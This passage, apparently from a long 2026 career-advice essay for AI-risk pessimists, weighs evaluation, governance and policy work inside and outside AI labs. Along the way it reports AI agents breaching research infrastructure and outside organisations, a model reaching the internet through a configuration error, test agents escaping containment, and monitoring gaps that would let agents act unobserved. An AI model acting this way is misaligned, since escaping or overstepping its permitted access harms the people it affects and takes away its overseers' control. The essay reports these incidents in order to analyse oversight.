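Outside testers have more freedom, but a lab can still restrict what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post about it. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. It also warns against treating the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information.

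The Hugging Face investigation went further. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they admit that the agents were often unreliable. They say they kept in mind while editing that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

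In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. A dispute over publication followed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both labs were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

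On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

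Communicating with outside evaluators can be risky for lab employees. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. A pessimist who joins a lab hoping to warn the outside world should learn exactly what their contract allows.

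Government testers are closer to people who could order a halt. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, can test open-weight models without permission, as both did with GLM-5.2, but they generally need a lab's help to test a closed model before release. OpenAI said in August that it would work with relevant government agencies on Astra. Officials also need political leaders willing to act on bad news, and CNBC reports that President Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing" and intends to let them keep policing themselves.

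Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The last condition matters most to a pessimist. An embedded evaluator who can publish has a chance of persuading governments, rival labs and the public, and so doesn't have to rely only on the lab's leaders choosing to stop.

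A pessimist with the right skills should therefore usually prefer METR or a government institute to the same work at a lab, as long as the outside evaluators have real access to the models. The case for working at a lab is strongest for tasks that outsiders still can't do, such as deciding how to contain a dangerous test before it starts, or examining a model that the lab uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

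## Can internal governance stop a lab whose alignment work is failing?

Only a few people at a lab have the authority to act on a dangerous test result. A pessimist in a governance job would hope to influence them or write rules they feel bound to follow. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about what this work can achieve. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, while OpenAI twice paused some of its most important training.

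### Who can tell a lab to stop

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts write a risk report every three to six months, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the company's plans can go ahead, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models pose much of the danger anyway. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers.

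The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. A programme manager can draft a rule or point out a breach, but the people the rule restrains can propose changing it.

OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024 to advise its full board (Associated Press, *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training*, 2024). That September, it made the committee independent and gave it authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). A delayed launch isn't enough for a pessimist about alignment, since the lab could still use the model for its own research.

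A lab can also dissolve the team that applies its framework. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

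Some employees below the top can stop particular pieces of work. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This lets them stop one training run, but not the company's plans.

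Labs also have reporting channels. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board gets an update every quarter. But these channels are for breaches of the policy, so an employee who objects to training a dangerous model has no breach to report if the policy allows the training.

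### What a pessimist needs

Rogero, who advises people never to join a lab, asks which labs could notice that their efforts are failing and stop scaling up until they understand more. He thinks no major lab could. Someone pessimistic about alignment needs a lab to stop even while its rivals continue, and to stay stopped for as long as the problem lasts.

Stopping a lab whose alignment work is failing is much harder than pausing one to repair a security flaw, because the lab would have to tell its investors and staff that it had no restart date.

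In 2023, Anthropic wrote that if alignment turned out to be too hard, its role would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", and that it should act as though this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise. Critics complain that the company has never explained what evidence would lead it to sound the alarm. Without an agreed standard, a governance employee has to persuade the leadership that alignment is failing when the company has the most to lose by accepting it.

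### Two promises that didn't last

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Critics say the team never got that share. By May 2024, the executive in charge of safety had resigned and OpenAI had effectively disbanded his team, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*.

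When US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI replied that it had always covered safety work across the company. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say it expected many teams to contribute, but it dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, a much narrower goal than safety in general. It also spread the 20% over four years without a timetable, so it could supply very little for years without clearly breaking the promise.

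Alignment researchers got fewer chips than the company had promised, even though their team was prominent and the commitment was public. A pessimist may not mind the loss to alignment research, but it is bad news for anyone hoping to restrain a lab through its promises.

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

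Those recommendations include the rule a pessimist would most want. A developer whose AI can dramatically speed up AI research would have to make a strong argument that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic promises to assess its models' alignment and publish its findings, but it doesn't promise to stop if it can't make that argument.

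It does still promise to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. It will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

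If pessimists are right, no competitor can honestly show that a superhuman system is safe, so the second situation won't arise near superintelligence. The first could arise, but the promise no longer applies if a rival catches up. Neither would keep Anthropic stopped in a close race between labs that all lack a solution, which is what most pessimists expect.

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that it could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The point about research shouldn't persuade a pessimist, who expects the research to fail. Who sets the pace matters for accidents and misuse in the meantime, but not for the final catastrophe if nobody can control superintelligence.

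Another defence of the rewrite is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this was because the declaration had burdensome consequences. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The timing doesn't prove why the company changed the rule. But this defence is more troubling for people who write such rules, because it shows that a strict rule can put pressure on the people who measure whether it applies.

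Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and takes significant responsibility for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that the company let people believe it had made a firmer promise. A critic in the comments calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and says the old text clearly read as unconditional.

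The critic seems right about the text, and Karnofsky seems right about how much it could bind the company. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but any company can do that. If Anthropic would have abandoned the pledge once keeping it became hard, a pessimist lost less in February than it appeared, and learned not to rely on a framework when it matters most.

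### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that internal governance can stop a lab. On 20 July, the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

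OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Even if that run would otherwise have begun on 20 July, the delay was less than six weeks. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

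The September pause was broader but shorter. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the agents OpenAI used to test its restricted systems found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used.

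Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, most likely because its models had earlier breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

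| Decision | Trigger | How long it lasted | Who decided | Did safety or governance staff cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra was Critical | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Not public; Altman announced it | Partly: the assessors' evidence was one of two stated reasons |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Not public | Not known |
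| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, summer | Probably its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Open-ended | Not public; Jain explained it | Probably: its researchers had voiced concerns |

These decisions are evidence that a lab can slow down even while its rivals continue. Altman said in August that OpenAI had acted alone, although he wanted shared standards for the industry. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of hacking risks.

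But both training pauses were for repairs. OpenAI improved its isolation, monitoring and alignment training, then resumed. It had promised to restart in the autumn "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition.

On 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

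### How much credit governance staff deserve

Both training pauses followed incidents in which models escaped their restrictions. Governance staff may have prepared the plans OpenAI used, or argued for a longer pause than executives wanted. The leadership might also have done the same without them, since letting a model attack more companies would have been terrible for business. The public record doesn't show whether governance staff made a difference, and none of these accounts credits the board committee with a decision.

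The shelved model is better evidence for influence from within. Associated Press attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, and the head of safety defended it publicly. However, researchers who test a model's behaviour aren't necessarily governance staff. Customers also don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it as well as a safety one.

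A governance employee may have more influence over when a lab restarts training than over whether it stops. After an accident, executives need someone to write down what has to change before training can resume. A pessimist in that job could ask for outside verification of the fixes, or for better evidence that the model is aligned. This would probably make restarts slower and safer. But the pessimist would have to accept that colleagues will eventually declare the conditions met, perhaps based on tests that a deceptive model could pass.

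### Can one employee change what a lab does?

Rogero doubts that a new employee can do much, even as a whistleblower. He expects labs to reserve their most important information for senior researchers, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some people already inside the labs say privately that they would speak out about an imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do.

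Anthropic's policy partly answers this objection, because the company promises to share unredacted risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff. An employee who reads one can compare it with the public version and complain if the company has hidden something important. But the staff get the final report, so most of them will learn of a decision after the leadership has made it.

Rogero also thinks a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the law prevents a lab from firing them, the lab can move them away from sensitive work, so they have to choose their moment and may wait too long. An internal complaint is easier to repeat, but it relies on the leaders who made the decision. OpenAI's disputed firing of three employees in October makes this worry more serious.

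People who leave a lab aren't always free to speak about it. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, but its policy now rules out any that would prevent people from raising safety concerns. A pessimist has good reason to read the contract before joining, when they have the least to lose by refusing to sign.

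Rogero still worries that there may never be a single clear warning sign. He already sees plenty of evidence that labs are taking terrible risks, so he can't tell what further evidence would convince a politician. The attack on Hugging Face was clearer than he might have expected, and the public learned of it without a whistleblower because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Yet OpenAI treated it as a failure of containment and training that it could correct, so even a sign clear enough to stop a lab for two weeks may not persuade its leaders that they should never build the next model.

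People who disagree with Rogero accuse him of being fatalistic about labs in particular. They argue that a company consists of people, so their beliefs will affect what it does. One points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so employees can raise the subject openly. A sceptic answers that employees can mention it, but the company will sideline anyone whose concern gets in the way of its goals. Rogero thinks that even if Anthropic's researchers advised against training the next model, the company couldn't follow that advice for long without losing its investors.

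The 2026 pauses fit both accounts, since labs did listen, and then most of the work resumed within weeks.

Another reply is that even a tiny effect can be worthwhile. In a world of eight billion people, raising the chance of a halt by a hundredth of a percentage point would save almost 800,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can tell whether a particular employee has that effect, no effect, or a harmful one.

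80,000 Hours advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. It suggests that employees, especially at a smaller company, can become part of its conscience by talking to colleagues, complaining, whistleblowing or resigning, but it thinks these steps often make no difference and may backfire. It also warns that social pressure from colleagues may change a new employee's mind, and that a stake in the company adds a financial reason to change it.

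That advice dates from 2024 but still seems right. The pauses give a pessimist some reason to want a job with a say in incidents, launches or restarts, but much less reason to take an unrelated job and hope to make the company more cautious by talking to colleagues.

Resigning publicly may sometimes work better than staying. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a more cautious stance in September after resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, and after disclosures about its agents. Nobody outside the company knows how much each contributed.

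### How much time one lab's stop would buy

Suppose the leading lab would build superintelligence in 36 months and its closest rival in 40. The leader would delay superintelligence by four months if it stopped forever, and by at most two weeks if it paused for two weeks.

A short pause probably delays a lab by less than the length of the pause. OpenAI's researchers kept working on other things, and a lab can keep adding chips during a pause and then train faster afterwards. Rivals don't have to pause at all. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

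Even so, a brief delay is worth a lot when measured in life-years. If catastrophe is certain and OpenAI's 11-day pause delayed it by the full 11 days, eight billion people gained a total of about 240 million years of life. An employee who deserved 1% of the credit would account for about 2.4 million of those years. If the pause delayed catastrophe by only an hour, the same employee's share would be about 9,000 years.

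In this simple example, Anthropic's remaining promise expires at about the point where stopping would no longer gain time. But real races are less predictable. In the earlier example of six competing groups, if one quits for good, the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in a given year rises from 53% to 59%, whether or not that group was ahead. Anthropic's old pledge could have required such a stop, but the new one doesn't.

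A stop could also influence governments. If a leading lab announced that it was stopping because it didn't know how to align its next model, they would have to take the claim seriously, since the company would be giving up a fortune by stopping. This could raise the chance of a wider halt, which matters more to a pessimist than a few months' delay. OpenAI's announcements were much less alarming because they described problems the company was already fixing.

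At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of going further by coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that the labs may find it hard to agree on one. A governance employee could achieve more by helping to write the terms of such an offer, or helping to make the company explain honestly why it had stopped, than by adding another week to a pause.

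## Can policy staff at a lab help bring about limits on every lab?

If one lab stops while its rivals continue, little time is gained. A law could stop every lab in a country, and a treaty could do the same across borders. Policy staff work every day with the people who could order such a halt. But the lab pays them to argue for positions that suit it, and a lab that wants to keep building has little reason to fund arguments for stopping. A pessimist about alignment could therefore see this as the most valuable of the five jobs or the most harmful.

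### How a lab changes a bill

Once executives have approved a position, policy staff comment on the text of bills and send legislators formal letters listing the changes the company wants. If a law leaves details to a regulator, such as what an auditor has to check, policy staff negotiate those too.

California's SB 1047, from 2024, is a good example of what policy staff can achieve. Under the bill, developers of the largest models would have had to write safety plans that met certain standards, and the state could have sued them before any harm occurred. Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended. By one critic's count, legislators granted five of its nine requests in full and three in part. The governor vetoed the bill.

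More recently, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), by the journalist Rebecca Kern in Broadband Breakfast, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI laws in New York and Illinois. Kern expects a federal law modelled on these to meet less resistance, because the companies have already given their input. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the approach "reverse federalism". If enough states pass similar laws, they can set a national standard before Congress acts.

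The state laws require fairly little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York has similar rules and an oversight office. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Representative Sam Liccardo says in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that the federal measures that both large developers and safety advocates support are also disclosure, transparency and outside audits. He thinks Congress could move quickly on these. A lab could comply with all the state and federal measures and still build superintelligence.

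### When a weak law is worse than none

Weak laws might still be a useful first step. Incident reports could alert officials to something dangerous, and an office that audits labs could later enforce a limit on them. But a weak law can also block a stronger one, especially if it is a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state law.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but AI safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough. In July the two representatives introduced its rules on catastrophic risk separately, as the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's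 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year preemption period, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a tech trade group, answered that companies need one standard to follow in all 50 states, and that inconsistent rules could hurt small businesses most. For someone who expects superintelligence soon, a three-year preemption period might last until it arrives.

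Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict federal limit has a 12% chance of passing if Congress hasn't already passed a weak law, and that a lab's lobbyists raise the chance of the weak law from 30% to 60%. If the weak law leaves voters satisfied and states powerless, passing it might lower the chance of a strict limit to 4%. The lobbying would then cut the overall chance of a strict limit from 9.6% to 7.2%. But if the weak law creates a regulator that uncovers alarming things, passing it might instead raise the chance of a strict limit to 16%, and the lobbying would raise the overall chance from 13.2% to 14.4%. The employee who lobbied for the bill would probably not know at the time which effect it was having.

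Preemption has since lost support. In November, Trahan published changes that would leave stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and that none would override stronger state laws.

### How far the proposals are from a halt

A halt would have to cover every developer that could build superintelligence, and stop training and internal use as well as sales. Governments would also need a way to detect violations.

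The White House accord of September 2026 does very little to bring about limits on every lab. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) prefers it to years of slow rulemaking by federal agencies, and praises it for avoiding "a complete stalling" of superintelligence development. A pessimist about alignment would want that stall. The accord has had some practical effect, though, since the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

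Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety rules. These could bind a reluctant competitor such as SpaceXAI, which is already fighting California's AI transparency rules in court, though the national rules could still be lax.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal yet. Penalties would be up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have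 to justify its order, and could then go to court.

A pessimist would worry about the word "imminent", because a misaligned model that behaved well might not look imminently catastrophic to a judge until it was too late. The power also applies to particular models, so a rival could carry on with a different one. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes how the government had already restricted Claude Fable 5, within days of its June release, before Congress had passed the bill. Depending on the legal basis for that order, the FRONTIER Act might have narrowed a power that officials were already using.

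Trahan's rewrite would let officials act earlier by ordering a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for labs that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require labs to keep the ability to shut a model down (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*). That ability would be useful for carrying out a halt, but someone would still have to order one.

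Anthropic's position is stricter than the accord. According to Transformer, the company said in June that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises. Labs would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. The government could block models it considered unsafe, and labs would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

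Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. Pessimists already believe that, so they disagree with Amodei more about alignment than about policy, and a policy employee is badly placed to settle that disagreement.

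| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Passed | Nothing directly; labs must disclose and report, and in Illinois undergo audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing that a signatory insists on doing |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan is rewriting it | In the July version, a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
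| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Newly announced | The release of an advanced model without government approval |
| Amodei's outline | One executive's proposal | Models the government considers unsafe, and for 60 to 90 days the use of a new model to build the next |
| Bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Proposed | Superintelligence, permanently |

Only the last of these would forbid superintelligence itself, and even that would need other countries to do the same.

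Amodei's waiting period could still gain a useful amount of time. If superintelligence is five generations of models away and every wait delays the next generation by its full length, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 10 to 15 months. The real delay would be shorter, because labs could keep working with older models while they waited, and an American law wouldn't bind developers in China. But an employee who helped turn a possible 60-day wait into a firm 90-day one might gain up to five months, more than the four months gained in the earlier example if the leading lab stopped forever.

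### Did Anthropic fight the rules it now supports?

Critics say Anthropic has lobbied against the kind of regulation it praises in public. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training, and that models should have to pass them before release. A year later, the company asked California to drop most of the provisions in SB 1047 that the state could enforce before harm occurred. It also opposed giving a new state agency the power to set safety requirements. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic of proposing amendments that would send the bill through extra committees, and called this "a cynical procedural move".

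The critics also point to a New York State bill. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark warned that its fines were a real risk to smaller companies. A defender of the bill replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train their models.

In 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson said that SB 1047 as it then stood could reduce America's competitive advantage, and that the company wanted the bill to focus on frontier safety. Anthropic also argued that nobody yet knew the best practices that the state would be enforcing. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. In its final letter, the company listed mandatory safety plans among the bill's benefits, but it never formally endorsed the bill.

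Anthropic's own letters support the charge that it opposed enforcement before any harm had occurred. The more serious claims, that it tried to kill the bill and privately opposed mandatory safety policies in Europe, come largely from unnamed people, so outsiders can't check them. The critic who collected the evidence also thinks other labs behaved worse.

Not knowing the best practices is a fair reason to avoid detailed rules. But if nobody knows how to make a model safe, it might be better to conclude that nobody should build it yet. Anthropic drew the conclusion that let it keep building, and a policy employee there would have had to defend that.

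Amodei's November outline reverses much of the 2024 position, since it would let the government block a model that hadn't yet harmed anyone. Employees may have argued for the change, but the Hugging Face attack and the election of a Congress likely to regulate AI could also explain it. Anthropic says it already does many of the things Amodei proposes, so a law requiring them might cost its competitors more than it cost Anthropic.

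Motives are just as hard to separate in the dispute over open-weight models. More than 50 companies signed a letter defending these models in July. According to Masnick (2026), in *frontier models*, OpenAI and Google joined late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. Restrictions would help Anthropic's business, but a pessimist might want them too. An employee could easily persuade the company to support such restrictions, but it would probably have done so anyway. The employee would make more difference by persuading it to support a limit that cost it money, which is much harder.

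### What the employees' letter achieved

The best evidence that insiders can press for restraint comes from employees who spoke for themselves. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand people at frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which later passed 1,300 signatories. They warned that some labs might be close to fully automating AI research, after which AI could advance too quickly for people to oversee.

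The signatories recognised that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, a much weaker request than asking them to stop it.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that progress should be slow enough for safety to keep up, and proposed evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies, and global cooperation. Within days, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed him. The White House accord came later that month, and labs began to admit outside evaluators. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security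 and alignment.

Nobody can say how much of this the letter caused. Anthropic's call for an option to pause and the FRONTIER Act came before it. The Hugging Face attack, which became public 12 days earlier, would have alarmed people anyway. But executives find it hard to dismiss a warning from more than a thousand people who build the models, and Amodei adopted the letter's phrase. The international effort has moved more slowly. The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which is far less than having tools to verify that both sides have slowed down.

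Other insiders want much narrower limits. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but objects to treating any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. The same essay quotes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Much of that acceleration would be legal under a law that required human control but didn't limit the pace of development.

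### Inside a lab or outside?

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to help design its model's character, argues that labs are well placed to promote restraint. A lab can show that a precaution is practical by adopting it. It can also share evidence that its own models are dangerous, and when it supports a regulation, legislators know that the lab itself would have to obey the rule. He therefore doubts that people who want restraint should generally prefer to work outside the labs. The opposing argument is that restraint mainly means restraining labs, so labs have strong incentives to resist it, and people who want it should choose an employer without those incentives.

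Carlsmith concedes much of this. He is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling cost to its business, and he thinks he might push harder for regulation than the company does. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he would support the right kind of global ban on building it until people understand much more.

He can say so in public partly because he doesn't represent the company to governments. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Several employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A lobbyist who called for one in a meeting with senators, against the company's official position, would probably soon lose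 the job.

80,000 Hours thinks some governance roles at labs might be among the best jobs for reducing risk. But it also warns that some lab roles could be extremely harmful, and says people should be willing to leave. Its warning about conflicts of interest applies most strongly to policy staff, because their job is to represent their employer's interests, whereas a security engineer's employer may happen to want what the engineer wants.

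Outsiders have influenced the same bills. Fathom, a nonprofit, had developed the idea of licensing competing organisations to verify labs' safety. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) praised them for adopting the idea and asked them to let the government push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan's November rewrite included such a power. Others may have asked for it too, but Fathom could make the request without first persuading a lab's executives.

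Congress is likely to need more people for this work. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and members of both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI bills. The public seems receptive. A September poll that Townhall cites found that a majority favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

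Getting enough votes is still hard. A Senate bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects a veto to be a serious obstacle because Trump opposes binding AI regulation.

A lab's lobbyists have one advantage, which is their political contacts. OpenAI's congressional job requires years of experience working with Republicans, whose votes a strict law would need. If OpenAI backed such a law, the person in that job might do more to help pass it than another think-tank researcher could. The same contacts would be equally useful for passing a weak law.

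Government staff aren't always freer than lab staff to push for limits. Officials in the executive branch work for a president who opposes binding rules, while an aide to a sympathetic member of Congress can openly help draft them. People at think tanks and campaign groups have no votes and less inside information, but they can argue for a halt or develop the verification tools that the letter's signatories wanted. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* calls AI safety advocacy careers impactful and often neglected, and recommends them to pragmatic people with strong social skills.

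A pessimist should therefore usually do policy work outside the labs. The main exception is working at a lab whose leaders already want binding limits on it and will let the employee negotiate for those limits. Anthropic has come closer to this since November, but the employee would still have to represent a company that rejects a pause.

A pessimist could work for some limits that legislators could support whatever they believe about misalignment. Wiblin suggests that Congress could bar labs from training more powerful models until they can stop China from stealing their weights, and he thinks members of both parties might agree. RAND estimated in 2024 that protection against the most capable states might take five years to develop, so a strict standard could temporarily halt the training of more powerful models in the United States. The labs would probably ask their own policy staff to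 get the standard lowered.

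## Do these jobs speed up AI development as research jobs do?

A lobbyist who gets a security standard lowered may bring superintelligence closer without doing any research. So jobs outside research can have an acceleration cost too. A job can speed up AI development in four ways:

- It can improve models directly, for example through a better training method.
- It can make models fit to sell, so that customers help pay for the next round of training.
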